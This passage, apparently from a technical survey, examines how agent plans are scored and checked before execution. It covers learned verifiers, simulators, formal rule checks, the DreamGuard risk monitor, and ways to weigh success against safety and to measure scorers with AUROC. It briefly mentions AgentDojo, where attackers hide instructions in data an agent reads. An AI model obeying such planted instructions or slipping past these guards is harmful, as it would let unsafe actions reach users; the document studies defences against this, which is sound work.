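A verifier learns from labelled attempts instead of relying on a prompt. Collecting the labels and training the model takes a lot of work and computation, but a small verifier can then need less computation to run than a large judge. *PlanGuard* (2026) trains a verifier to detect unsafe plans for robots and other physical agents. The verifier reads the complete plan before the agent acts, and learns to give a verdict and a reason from annotated plans and a larger model. Its tests include categories it didn't see in training. It can still miss a danger that the annotations and the larger model both missed, since neither shows what happens when a robot follows the plan.

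In software engineering, a verifier usually takes a whole finished run as input and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the run solved the task. The score, in SWE-RM for example, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This formula reduces a long run to a single token, so it doesn't show why a run scored badly.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, have their verifier predict the results of tests before it gives a score. It works on a patch, the set of code changes with which an agent tries to fix a bug:

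1. The verifier reads the bug report, the patch and the code of the tests.
2. It reasons about how the patched program would behave, then writes a report of which tests pass and which fail.
3. It gives the patch a 1 if every required test passes in the report, and otherwise a 0.
4. It does all this three times, and the average is the score. The system submits the patch with the highest score.

Sun and colleagues trained the verifier on 21,000 examples with real test results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, their agent solved 55.0% with one candidate and 68.2% when the verifier chose among eight. Two earlier verifiers, choosing from the same candidates, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The written reasoning seems to be important, since it raised the verifier's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in an experiment with 4,000 training examples. The final verifier agreed with the real tests 75.4%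 of the time, and about 22% of the patches it passed were wrong.

However, the verifier's prompt also contains the project developers' correct patch and the benchmark's tests, neither of which exists for a new bug. The earlier verifiers judge from the agent's run, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the nine-point lead comes from predicting a report and how much from having the correct patch and tests. The three repetitions may also add little, because Sun and colleagues used a setting meant to make the model's output deterministic.

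The method is more promising than the 68.2% figure. A verifier for plan B could predict the free-space script's output and list the files the plan would change, and a fixed rule could turn these predictions into a score. After the run, the builder could compare each prediction with what happened and see whether the verifier misjudged the space or missed a file, which a single probability wouldn't show. But the verifier would check only what the script and the list cover, and its accuracy would have to be measured without an answer in the prompt.

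### Simulators and formal checks

A simulator applies the plan to a model of the environment and reports what happens. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* tests language models on 200 planning scenarios involving self-driving cars, automatic insulin delivery, home devices and meetings. The language model writes a complete plan in a structured format, and a simulator checks whether the plan is safe and feasible before any of it runs. If the plan is unsafe, the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If those fail, the system escalates or falls back to a safe state. The language models did well on easy and medium scenarios but much worse on hard ones with several devices.

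For the disk task, a simulator could apply plan A to a list of the server's files and report the space freed and the files lost. It would need little compute and would always give the same answer for the same plan. Most of the work is in building it and keeping it accurate. If the list doesn't record which programs use each file, the simulator won't report that plan A breaks the payroll.

Simple rules can catch many errors without simulating everything. *SAGE* (2026) checks that the conditions for each of a robot's steps hold before the robot acts, such as a container being open before the robot puts something in it. Across four models and 38 tasks, it stopped 206 actions that broke such a condition. Success per step rose by 10.7 percentage points for the simplest planner, but the gains for three more structured planners were smaller and not statistically significant. Such a check is most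 useful when plans contain many of the errors it looks for.

*Soteria* (2026) goes further and tries to prove, before the agent calls any tool, that the whole plan obeys a set of written rules. One rule could be that no file is deleted before it is copied. The proof relies on a description of what each tool does. If the description says the archive command copies every file but the real command skips very large ones, plan B will pass the proof and still lose data. The proving software also sometimes fails to reach an answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports similar weaknesses throughout the field: written rules can be wrong, models of the environment can be inaccurate, and blocking unsafe actions one at a time can leave the whole task unsafe.

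These checks mostly answer yes or no, so they can remove plans but can't rank the ones that pass.

Where nobody can write a simulator by hand, a model called a world model can learn to predict what the environment will do. Sun and colleagues also trained one that predicts the output of commands while an agent is working. The agent MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the bugs with real output and 60.2% with predicted output, even though this world model also had the correct patch in its prompt.

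### DreamGuard's predictions of risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to catch harm that builds up over several steps. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, but together they leak the file.

Before each action, a fixed language model turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far, uses these lists to predict what the summary will be after the action. The network is fast because it doesn't write out the expected result in words.

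Two classifiers then read the predicted summary. One estimates immediate hazard, the chance that this action itself causes harm. The other estimates accumulated risk, which is meant to rise as harm approaches. Its training label for a step that comes d steps before the harmful one is

label = exp(−(d − 1)/1.5), for d = 1, 2 or 3

The labels are 1 for the harmful step and the step just before it, 0.51 for the step two before the harm, 0.26 for the step three before, and 0 for all earlier steps. In use, DreamGuard averages the accumulated risk over recent steps and combines it with the immediate hazard into one score. It blocks the action if the immediate hazard exceeds one limit and holds it if the combined score exceeds another.

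DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds on average to make each decision, while two guards that prompt a language model at every step take 5 to 19 seconds. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs in the test set and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. The published rates for this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7% may be one safe run out of 27. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues used the limits they had set on SafetyDrift for this test, and suggest that resetting them with local data would help.

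They also tested the system on a third benchmark with parts removed to see what each contributed. When the classifiers read the current summary instead of the predicted one, false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the share of unsafe runs caught barely changed (77.2% to 76.1%). Prediction therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Without the running summary, the system flagged every unsafe run but also 73.7% of the safe ones.

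In a live test, a GPT-5.1 agent stayed safe in 35 of 48 unsafe cases with DreamGuard, compared with 9 without a guard. It completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a guard. With the next-best guard, it stayed safe in 32 unsafe cases and also completed 47 harmless tasks.

DreamGuard can score the first action of plan A before anything runs, but scoring later actions requires observations that don't exist yet. A builder could feed each predicted summary back in to score a whole plan, but errors would build up, and the published tests only cover predictions one action ahead. The predictions also aren't human-readable, so if plan A gets a high risk score, the operator can't tell whether the system predicted data loss or just reacted to a deletion command.

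### Why choosing among finished runs is easier

Even a perfect scorer is less accurate before a run than after it, because the same plan can succeed one day and fail the next. Suppose plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 60%, independently of each other. An agent that must use a perfect scorer to choose in advance picks B and succeeds 60% of the time. If it can instead run both plans in separate copies of the server and then use the scorer to choose, it fails only when both plans fail, so it succeeds 80% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.4). The extra 20 percentage points come from observing the outcomes, so no signal about the plans alone can provide them.

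How far each result applies to plans depends on whether the method was tested on plans or on finished runs. *PlanGuard*, *Soteria* and *Guardian Angels in the Wild* all check complete plans before execution, so their results apply directly, though only to similar tasks and to the faults they check for. The AUROCs for HTC and ARP were measured on finished runs, and a builder using the same signals on plan text should expect lower values. LatentSift's selection results have the same limit.

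SWE-World's verifier falls in between. It scores a patch before any test runs, as a plan scorer would, but by then the agent has made all its choices and the patch contains every change. Plan B contains only the instruction "move old files to the archive", so the agent still has to decide which files are old. A builder can narrow this gap by having the agent write more detailed plans, with exact paths and commands, so that it has fewer choices left to make after scoring. This helps only if the agent follows the plan.

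## Combining several signals into one number

For each disk plan, the scorer may have a verifier's prediction, a simulator's list of lost files and the agent's stated confidence. To choose a plan, the agent has to combine these signals into a single ranking.

Suppose they boil down to two estimates per plan. "Success" is the chance that the server has enough free space by tomorrow, and "safety" is the chance that nobody loses anything they need. Plan A, which deletes the old files, gets 0.95 for success and 0.70 for safety. Plan B, which archives them first, gets 0.80 and 0.98. Plan C, which asks the owner, gets 0 and 1, because a question frees no space and destroys nothing. The common rules treat these estimates very differently:

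| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 success and 0.3 safety | 0.875 | 0.854 | 0.300 | A |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.500 | B |
| Product | 0.665 | 0.784 | 0 | B |
| Safety of at least 0.95, then highest success | rejected | 0.80 | 0 | B |
| Safety of at least 0.99, then highest success | rejected | rejected | 0 | C |
| Expected utility, success worth 1 and harm costing 10 | −2.05 | 0.60 | 0 | B |

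The estimates are the same in every row, so the winner depends only on the rule. Among the rules that give every plan a score, only expected utility ranks asking above plan A.

### What each rule assumes about trade-offs

A weighted sum assumes that a gain in one quality can always make up for a loss in the other, at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.7 on success and 0.3 on safety, three percentage points of success make up for seven of safety. Plan A leads plan B by 15 points on success and trails by 28 on safety, so it scores slightly higher. Plan B scores higher if the weight on success is below about 0.65.

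Multiplying success by safety means that halving either one halves the score, and a plan with zero safety scores 0 however likely it is to succeed. If success and harm are independent, the product is also the chance that the plan succeeds without harm, which is easier to interpret than a weighted sum. But plan C scores 0, the same as a plan that is certain to destroy the files. If another plan has any chance of working, an agent that uses only the product will never ask the owner.

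Another option lies between the sum and the product. Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, score the security of program code, where one missing check may be all an attacker needs. They reject the ordinary weighted average because it lets a strong attribute compensate for a weak one. They use a weighted harmonic mean, in which low values pull the score down sharply:

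score = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

The x's are the qualities and the w's are weights that add up to 1. For the disk plans, equal weights give A 0.806 and B 0.881. But with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A still scores higher, 0.858 to 0.847, so a harsher formula doesn't necessarily correct for weights that undervalue safety.

Applying hard constraints before ranking rejects any plan below the safety limit, however well it scores on other signals, and ignores extra safety above the limit. With a limit of 0.95, a plan with a safety score of 0.951 can win on success, but one with 0.949 can't win at all. This suits conditions that a program can check exactly, such as whether the agent has permission to touch a folder. It suits rough estimates less well, because a small error can remove the best plan or let in a bad one.

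Expected utility works like expected loss but also counts good outcomes. For plan A it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.30 × 10 = −2.05. The builder has to put success and harm on one scale, which people often find uncomfortable, but the other rules require this too. Expected utility is a weighted sum here. Scoring success as 1 and harm as −10 is equivalent, apart from a constant, to using weights of about 0.09 and 0.91. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 imply that a harmful run is only 0.43 times as bad as a successful one is good, which a builder who chose them because "success matters more" probably didn't intend.

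The penalty for harm doesn't have to be exact. Plan A scores highest if the penalty is less than about 0.54 times the value of a success, plan C if it is more than 40 times that value, and plan B anywhere in between. Zero is the value of doing nothing, so plan A, at −2.05, scores worse than leaving the disk alone.

Plan C scores 0 only if we leave out what happens after the agent asks the owner. If the owner answers in time eight times out of ten, and the agent can then free the space safely, plan C scores 0.80 and beats plan B.

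### Weights chosen by hand

TrustBench uses a weighted sum to combine an agent's stated confidence with checks of sources, timeliness and safety. Sharma and colleagues first have the agent answer questions from its field and state its confidence in each answer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rates the answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, then converts stated confidence into an expected rating. The team fits separate curves for each agent and field. This seems sensible because GPT-OSS 20B was consistently overconfident, while Llama3 8B tended to be underconfident or to vary between fields.

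When the agent later proposes an action, TrustBench intercepts it before it runs. It looks up the stated confidence on the curve and runs checks that don't need a correct answer to compare with, such as whether the cited sources exist and whether the information is recent. A plug-in module for each domain supplies the details. The healthcare module, for instance, looks for evidence from trusted medical sources such as PubMed. The score is then

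Trust Score = 0.3 × recalibrated confidence + 0.7 × runtime checks

A high score lets the action run, a moderate one adds logging and monitoring, and a low one requires a person's confirmation or blocks the action. The median check takes less than 200 milliseconds.

Sharma and colleagues report that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87%, measured on a set of actions that had been harmful when agents ran without restrictions. Recalibrated confidence alone reduced these only slightly, while the full system left 10% to 13% of them. Using a module outside its own domain raised the harm rate by a relative 25% to 35%. If that rise starts from 10% to 13% of the original harm, a misplaced module leaves about 13% to 18%, which is still a large reduction. In their abstract, they also claim that domain modules reduced harm 35% more than generic checks did, but the experiment they describe compares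 modules used inside their domains with modules used outside them, not with generic checks.

The 87% measures how often TrustBench stopped harmful actions, but not how often it stopped harmless ones. A rule that blocked everything would score 100% on the same test. Sharma and colleagues say that task completion stayed high but give no figure, and they don't report how many actions they tested.

Most of these actions were also answers to questions. The three test sets cover medical exam questions, questions about financial reports, and general questions that invite common misconceptions. In the last set, a "harmful action" is a false or unsupported statement. These are single-answer tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a plan like B, where one command in the middle could cause the harm. The confidence curve predicts a small model's ratings, so it also repeats that model's mistakes.

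The weights are untested. Sharma and colleagues describe 0.3 and 0.7 as an empirical choice that reflects the greater reliability of the runtime checks, and they let users change the weights. But they compare the full system only with confidence alone, not with the checks alone, so their results can't show whether confidence contributes anything.

A second hand-weighted score shows how much can depend on such a choice. Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, built a marketplace in which language-model agents negotiate over the resources of a mobile network. Each agent picks an offer and explains its choice, and a fixed set of rules scores the message:

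trust = 0.15 × satisfaction + 0.85 × coherence

The satisfaction score averages three things: whether the offer is feasible, how well it serves the agent's stated goal, and whether it matches the mediator's recommendation. The coherence score weights the accuracy of the explanation's numbers at 0.8, its logic at 0.1 and its language at 0.1. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues chose rules instead of a model so that people could audit every part of the score.

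Multiplying the nested weights gives each part's share of the total. The accuracy of the numbers counts for 0.68 and the feasibility of the offer for only 0.05. An infeasible offer also can't match the mediator's recommendation, so it loses between 0.10 and 0.15 altogether. Logic and language, which the rules measure partly by technical vocabulary and varied sentences, together count for 0.17. An agent can therefore lose more trust for how it writes than for making an infeasible offer.

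Chatzistefanidis and colleagues publish both parts of the score for eight models, on a scale of 0 to 5, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with the two main weights swapped:

| Model | Satisfaction | Coherence | Published trust score | With weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.88 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.00 | 3.73 | 3.91 | 4.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 5.00 | 1.53 | 2.05 | 4.48 |

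The fine-tuned 1B model goes from last place to second, and GPT-4.1 drops from first to fifth. Human ratings are more consistent with the published weights on this point. Three people who assessed a sample of negotiations rated GPT-4.1 at 4.8 out of 5 and the fine-tuned 1B model at 3.1. But they rated the 1B model much higher with fine-tuning than without (3.1 against 1.8), whereas its trust score was slightly lower with fine-tuning (2.05 against 2.25).

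### Weights fitted to experts' choices

Instead of picking weights, a builder can infer them from the choices people make. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, did this for a travel-planning service at Trip.com. Their score starts with hard constraints. An itinerary that is malformed or includes invented hotels gets −3, and one that breaks common sense, for example by visiting a museum when it is closed, gets 0. Every other itinerary gets

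score = 2 + 1.00 × quality + w × preference match

Quality and preference match each range from 0 to 1, so a valid itinerary always scores higher than an invalid one. Quality is a weighted average of seven criteria, such as whether each day has a reasonable pace and whether nearby sights are grouped together.

To set the weights, Qu and colleagues had 203 travel experts who knew the destinations compare 1,468 pairs of valid itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. They then searched for the weights that most often reproduced the majority's choice. The best value of w was 1.40 for travellers who had written their own request, but 0.10 for those who had given only a destination and a duration, perhaps because the researchers had added these travellers' preferences from a fixed list. This suggests that one set of weights may not suit every task. For example, Plan B's delay might hardly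 matter on a quiet server but be unacceptable on one that will be full within the hour.

The resulting score agreed with the experts' majority on 60.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Two experts agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, and this disagreement limited how well even perfect weights could do. When Gemini-3.1-pro supplied the few ratings that need a language model, agreement was 61.2%. The same model reached 60.1% when it judged the two itineraries directly. The 95% confidence interval for the score's agreement runs from 53% to 67%, so there is little evidence that the score is more accurate than a good judge.

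Qu and colleagues also tested other weights, and agreement changed by less than three percentage points. Part of that test couldn't have revealed a problem, because they multiplied the weights on quality and preferences by the same factor, which can't change the order of two valid itineraries. To test how sensitive a ranking is to the weights, a builder should change the ratio between them, as in the disk example.

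Expert choices also can't show whether the trips went well, because nobody in the study travelled. The nearest evidence comes from the live service, where Qu and colleagues deployed a model they had trained with the rule-based part of the score. Users accepted 16.1% of its plans, compared with 7.35% of the previous model's. That is a large improvement in how attractive the plans are, but acceptance doesn't measure whether the trips went well.

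For a server, the builder could instead fit weights to recorded outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues do with a logistic regression on features of token probabilities. This method is better when several signals are evidence about the same event. If a judge and a simulator both predict lost files, the builder can use past runs to estimate how much weight to give each, accounting for how much they duplicate each other. But the people who would bear the loss have to decide how many successful clean-ups one lost file is worth, because that can't be learned from past runs.

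### Having a model estimate the terms or the total

Expected utility needs a probability and a value for each outcome, and a language model can estimate both. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, tested this with agents that work in pairs in a simulated house and can see only part of it. A model lists uncertain assumptions, such as whether the food is in the living room, arranges them in a tree and assigns an action to each combination. Each combination then gets a score:

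score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

The model rates likelihood, which is the chance that the assumptions hold, and gain, which is the progress the action would make if they do. Cost depends on how far the agent must walk or how long a message it must send, and λ sets how much cost matters. Asking the partner a question is one of the possible actions, so it is scored on the same scale as physical actions. Plan C needs to be scored the same way.

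This is close to expected utility, but it counts the gain as zero when the assumptions are false, even if the action does damage. Plan A would score well under the assumption that nobody needs the old files, and lose nothing for the possibility that somebody does. A builder would have to add a negative value for that case. The method also scores each combination separately, so an action that works under several gets credit only for the best of them, whereas expected utility would add them up.

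Seo and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of four experts on a scale of 1 to 5. The average error was 0.91 for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. This is weak agreement for numbers that the formula then multiplies, although they call it strong alignment. If expert ratings were spread evenly over the scale, someone who always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. The ratings contain some information, since combinations with at least one assumption that experts considered invalid had an average final score of 2.51, compared with 3.63 for the rest. All these figures measure agreement with experts, not with what happened in the house.

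The effect of λ is easier to judge because it shows up in the agents' performance. On a small benchmark of ten household tasks, agents needed 42.8 steps on average with λ at 1 and 58.7 with λ at 0.5. They needed only 47.3 with the scoring component removed, so a badly weighted score was worse than no score on these tasks.

A builder could also ask a model for the total instead of using a formula. Yarotskyi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 42 Java functions rather than on plans. In the formula-based version, a model decides whether each function follows each of 16 secure coding practices, and a weighted harmonic mean combines the answers. Each practice's weight reflects how often real vulnerabilities come from neglecting it. In the direct version, the model sees the function and the 16 answers and gives a trust score from 0 to 1.

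The direct scores missed the reference by 0.40 to 0.60 on average, a very large error on that scale. But the reference applied the same harmonic mean to human answers, which gave the formula an unfair advantage, because the models couldn't know its weights or how harshly it penalizes a missing practice. A stronger objection to the direct scores is that they varied a lot when the input was equivalent. The formula also did well in a test that doesn't depend on the reference. It scored secure versions of the functions clearly higher than vulnerable ones when the prompt spelled out what counts as following each practice.

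Because the answers are coded 0 or 1, the printed formula, taken literally, gives 0 if any practice is missing and 1 otherwise. The published scores include values in between, so the actual calculation must somehow keep a missing practice from always reducing the score to 0. A builder who copies this rule has to decide how to do this, since a single wrong "no" could otherwise eliminate a good plan.

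Together with the travel results, this supports having a model answer narrow questions and a fixed formula combine the answers. The main advantage is that the same answers always give the same score, and anyone can trace a bad score to the answer or weight that caused it. Accuracy is a smaller advantage, since the travel formula barely beat the best judge.

### One number or several

Sharma and colleagues argue against reducing trust to one number. TrustBench reports a score for each aspect along with its decision, and lists violations, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist. Separate numbers are also easier to test. The builder can compare Plan A's success and safety estimates with what happened, because each is the chance of a real event. The plan's weighted sum of 0.875 is not the chance of anything, so no record of outcomes could show that it should have been 0.80.

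If the numbers are kept separate, a system can drop any plan that is worse than another in every respect, without needing weights. Agoran's optimiser does this with throughput, delay, cost and energy use before the agents negotiate. It typically leaves 20 to 40 offers, none of which is better than another on every measure. Plans A, B and C would all survive such a comparison, since A is the most likely to succeed, C is the safest and B is between them on both.

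The agent has to choose one plan to run, which means trading one quality against another, even if nobody has written down the rate. Combining the qualities into a single number makes that rate explicit, so people can inspect it. A single number is also practical when there are many candidates, because it needs only one rating per plan. Qu and colleagues note that a judge that compares plans in pairs needs more and more comparisons as the list grows. Having a judge rate each plan separately avoids the extra comparisons but produces many ties. Gemini-3-flash agreed with the travel experts on 60.8% of pairs when ties were left out, but on only 51.6% when ties counted as errors.

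A builder can keep both by applying the weights last. The log for the disk task would then show 0.80 and 0.98 for plan B, along with the lost-file penalty of 10 that led the agent to choose it. An owner who thinks the penalty should be 50 could redo the calculation, get −0.20 for plan B, and see that the agent should have asked.

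## Testing whether the score separates good from bad plans for the same task

To find out whether the scorer puts good plans above bad ones, a builder has to score a set of plans, run them all and compare the scores with the outcomes. The owner can't find this out by redoing the calculation for plan B.

### Counting pairs

AUROC comes from counting pairs. The builder pairs every plan that succeeded with every plan that failed. A pair earns 1 point if the success has the higher score, half a point if the scores are equal, and nothing if the failure has the higher score:

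AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The result depends heavily on which pairs the builder includes. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to all ten plans for an easy task, and nine of them succeed. It gives 0.2 to all ten plans for a hard task, and two succeed. The scorer is perfectly calibrated, because both scores match the success rates. The 11 successes and 9 failures make 99 pairs:

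| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 72 | 72 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 16 | 8 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 2 | 0 |
| All | | 99 | 84.5 |

The pooled AUROC, which uses every pair, is 84.5/99, or 0.85. But only 25 of those pairs compare plans for the same task, and all 25 are ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.5. Using the score to choose between plans for the same task is therefore no better than choosing at random.

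Pooling can also make a good scorer look bad. Suppose another scorer gives the easy task's successes 0.3 and its failure 0.1, and gives the hard task's successes 0.9 and its failures 0.7. An agent using this scorer would always pick a plan that works, but the scorer's pooled AUROC is only 0.27.

The problem gets worse as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and the same number of attempts at each, at most one pair in 500 comes from a single task. The pooled figure therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between attempts at different tasks, which the agent never makes.

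Within-task AUROC has a simple meaning when the agent has two plans. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the other, and the within-task AUROC is A, the chosen plan succeeds with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)A

If two candidate plans each have an independent 50% chance of success, picking the one with the higher score succeeds 50% of the time at an AUROC of 0.5, 55% at 0.6 and 75% at 1. With more than two candidates, the choice depends on the top of the ranking, so AUROC is a rougher guide to the success rate.

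Even a perfect scorer can have a within-task AUROC well below 1 if luck affects the outcomes. In the earlier example, plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 60%, so a perfect scorer always ranks B first. When only one of them succeeds, it is B in 60% of cases, so the AUROC is 0.6.

### Recognising hard tasks without recognising bad attempts

Hathidara measured both abilities separately in the agent trained to predict its own success, which is based on Qwen2.5-7B. The training reward depends on the confidence c that the agent states with each action and on the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

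reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the agent states a chance of success c and the true chance is p, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when the agent states the true chance, so that c equals p.

A step in a successful run can get a high confidence because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of how far along the run is. Hathidara uses four measures to separate these effects:

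- Pooled AUROC compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one.
- Between-task AUROC replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only how well the agent recognises easy tasks.
- Within-task AUROC removes the effect of easy tasks.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC also removes the effect of position, by comparing attempts only at the same step number.

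The step number can help predict failure because failed and successful runs differ in length. If failures tend to run longer, most late steps belong to failures. Hathidara therefore tested a baseline that ignores the agent and scores earlier steps higher than later ones. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, this baseline had a pooled AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence. It also did better within tasks (0.75 against 0.65), so comparing attempts at the same task isn't enough when scores come from different points in a run. Over the first three steps alone, the baseline dropped to 0.50, which is chance, so those steps are a fairer test.

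The first round of training used recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Pooled AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85:

| Pooled AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
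| Confidence after training, with the effect of both removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The last row shows that the agent learned something beyond its position in the run. But in two of the three environments, position and length alone gave a better ranking. The WebShop figures are also uncertain because they come from only about 20 successful steps. Hathidara couldn't measure within-task AUROC because the recordings contained only one run per task.

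The second round trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task and four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, largely because the agent learned how rarely it succeeds. The AUROCs for the first three steps show what else it learned:

| First three steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
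| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Pooled AUROC improved with every version of the reward. Within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, didn't clearly improve with any of them. The agent had become better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

Scoring the first step is closest to scoring a plan, because the agent hasn't yet seen the result of any action. Pooled AUROC at that step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but within-task AUROC remained indistinguishable from guessing. A full plan contains more information than one action, so a plan scorer might do better within a task, but a good pooled AUROC doesn't show that it does.

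The agent may still have learned something about individual attempts, because these results rest on few tasks. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both a success and a failure, and the comparisons before and after training used 7 to 13 tasks. In TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three. But its average over those three steps was still only 0.51, and a control agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.52, so the improvement may have little to do with rewarding accurate confidence.

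### Tests on finished agent runs

A builder can also test a scorer on runs that other researchers have already labelled. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use tools. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, and the scorer has to pick the better one, so recognising easy tasks doesn't help. The scorer reads complete runs, including tool results, rather than just plans, which makes the test easier than scoring plans in advance.

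The pairs come from four families of tasks:

- Complex planning (484 pairs) requires several steps, sometimes while the user changes the request.
- Error recovery (361 pairs) includes tool errors or empty results that the agent has to deal with.
- Tool irrelevance (275 pairs) covers requests for which no available tool is useful.
- Safety refusal (51 pairs) covers requests that the agent should refuse.

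Wang and colleagues wanted bad runs that a scorer couldn't reject just for being long or badly formatted. About 70% of all runs were unaltered attempts by several models, which included natural mistakes. The researchers made another 8% by using fixed rules to insert a specific fault, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call unchanged. For the remaining 22%, a language model made a small edit to a highly rated run. It changed only the text the user sees and kept the tool calls and results, so the edited run looks almost as good as the original.

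Three ratings by language models determined which run was better, and a further check removed pairs where a direct comparison disagreed. Two people judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement was substantial in every family. However, the better run isn't always the only one that succeeded. Wang and colleagues attribute 54% of the rejected planning runs to redundant tool calls and 18% to wordiness. A scorer that predicts only success could reasonably give both runs in such a pair the same score.

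Qwen-Plus had the best overall accuracy, at 70%, where guessing would give 50%. No scorer was best at everything. GPT-5 was right on 85% of the safety pairs but only 46% of the 73 hardest planning pairs, which involve several requests from the user. Qwen-Plus was right on 69% of those planning pairs but only 56% of the safety pairs. The judges also tended to favour runs with unnecessary tool calls, and to reward an agent for retrying after an error even when it repeated the same call.

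Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply for the longest. Above 32,000 tokens, several scorers did worse than guessing. Judges that read both runs together were affected most, probably because they have twice as much to read. Few pairs can be that long, however, since the longest single run has about 30,000 tokens. Counting turns gives a different picture:

| Turns in the run | Judges comparing two runs | Models scoring each run alone |
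|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Short runs were hard too, but many of them come from the tool-irrelevance family, so they may be hard because of the type of task rather than their length. In the safety pairs, the rejected runs average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, so a scorer that preferred short runs might do well on those pairs. In the other families, the average lengths are nearly equal.

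Wang and colleagues also checked whether scorers that do well on these pairs make better choices. They had an agent make four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool use, and let different scorers choose one. Random choice scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, about half of the possible gain. A small Llama model that was right on only 51% of the Plan-RewardBench pairs scored 49.4, about the same as random choice.

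*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tested models that judge agents operating ordinary desktop software. People labelled 272 runs as successes or failures, and 346 individual steps as good or bad. The team left out tasks that none of the agents had solved and tasks that almost all had solved, which makes it harder for a model to do well just by recognising easy tasks. But the models judge each run by itself, so the results don't directly show whether they can choose between two attempts at the same task.

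The best single model, GLM-4.5V, judged 80% of the runs correctly. With one prompt, 77% of the runs it labeled successes were successes, and 90% of those it labeled failures were failures. With a stricter prompt, these figures were 83% and 78%. Neither prompt is better on both measures, because the stricter one mostly makes the model less likely to label a run a success.

Accepting a verdict only when three judgements agreed raised the figures to 90% and 93%. But the published rates imply that the three disagreed on about 35% of the runs, which got no verdict. This may be fine for a gate that can refer those cases to a person. It is less useful for ranking plans A, B and C, because it can't separate two plans that get the same verdict or two that get none.

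The team examined 53 errors by GLM-4.5V. About two-thirds came from faulty reasoning or misread screenshots, and only one came from missing evidence. In that case, the agent had correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB, but the screenshots didn't show the file size, so no reader could have told from them whether the agent had succeeded.

### When success at picking the winner is not enough

Instead of computing AUROC, a builder could let the scorer choose among several attempts at the same task and count how often the chosen one succeeds. This measures what the agent needs from a ranking, but it can miss important differences between scorers.

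*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers for software repairs. Choosing among candidates with either verifier improved the results by almost the same amount (4.7% and 4.5%), but one verifier's AUROC was 0.095 higher and it was about three times better calibrated. An agent trained with the better-calibrated verifier's scores as rewards improved steadily, while training with the other verifier's scores eventually collapsed.

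They explain that choosing a winner depends only on which candidate scores highest, but training uses the score of every run. The weaker verifier often gave low scores to successful runs and high scores to failed ones, so the scores of the two groups overlapped. This overlap would also be a problem for a gate, because no limit would separate the good plans from the bad. An operator who wants to block plan A as well as choose between B and C therefore needs to test both whether the best plan scores highest and whether a limit can separate good plans from bad.

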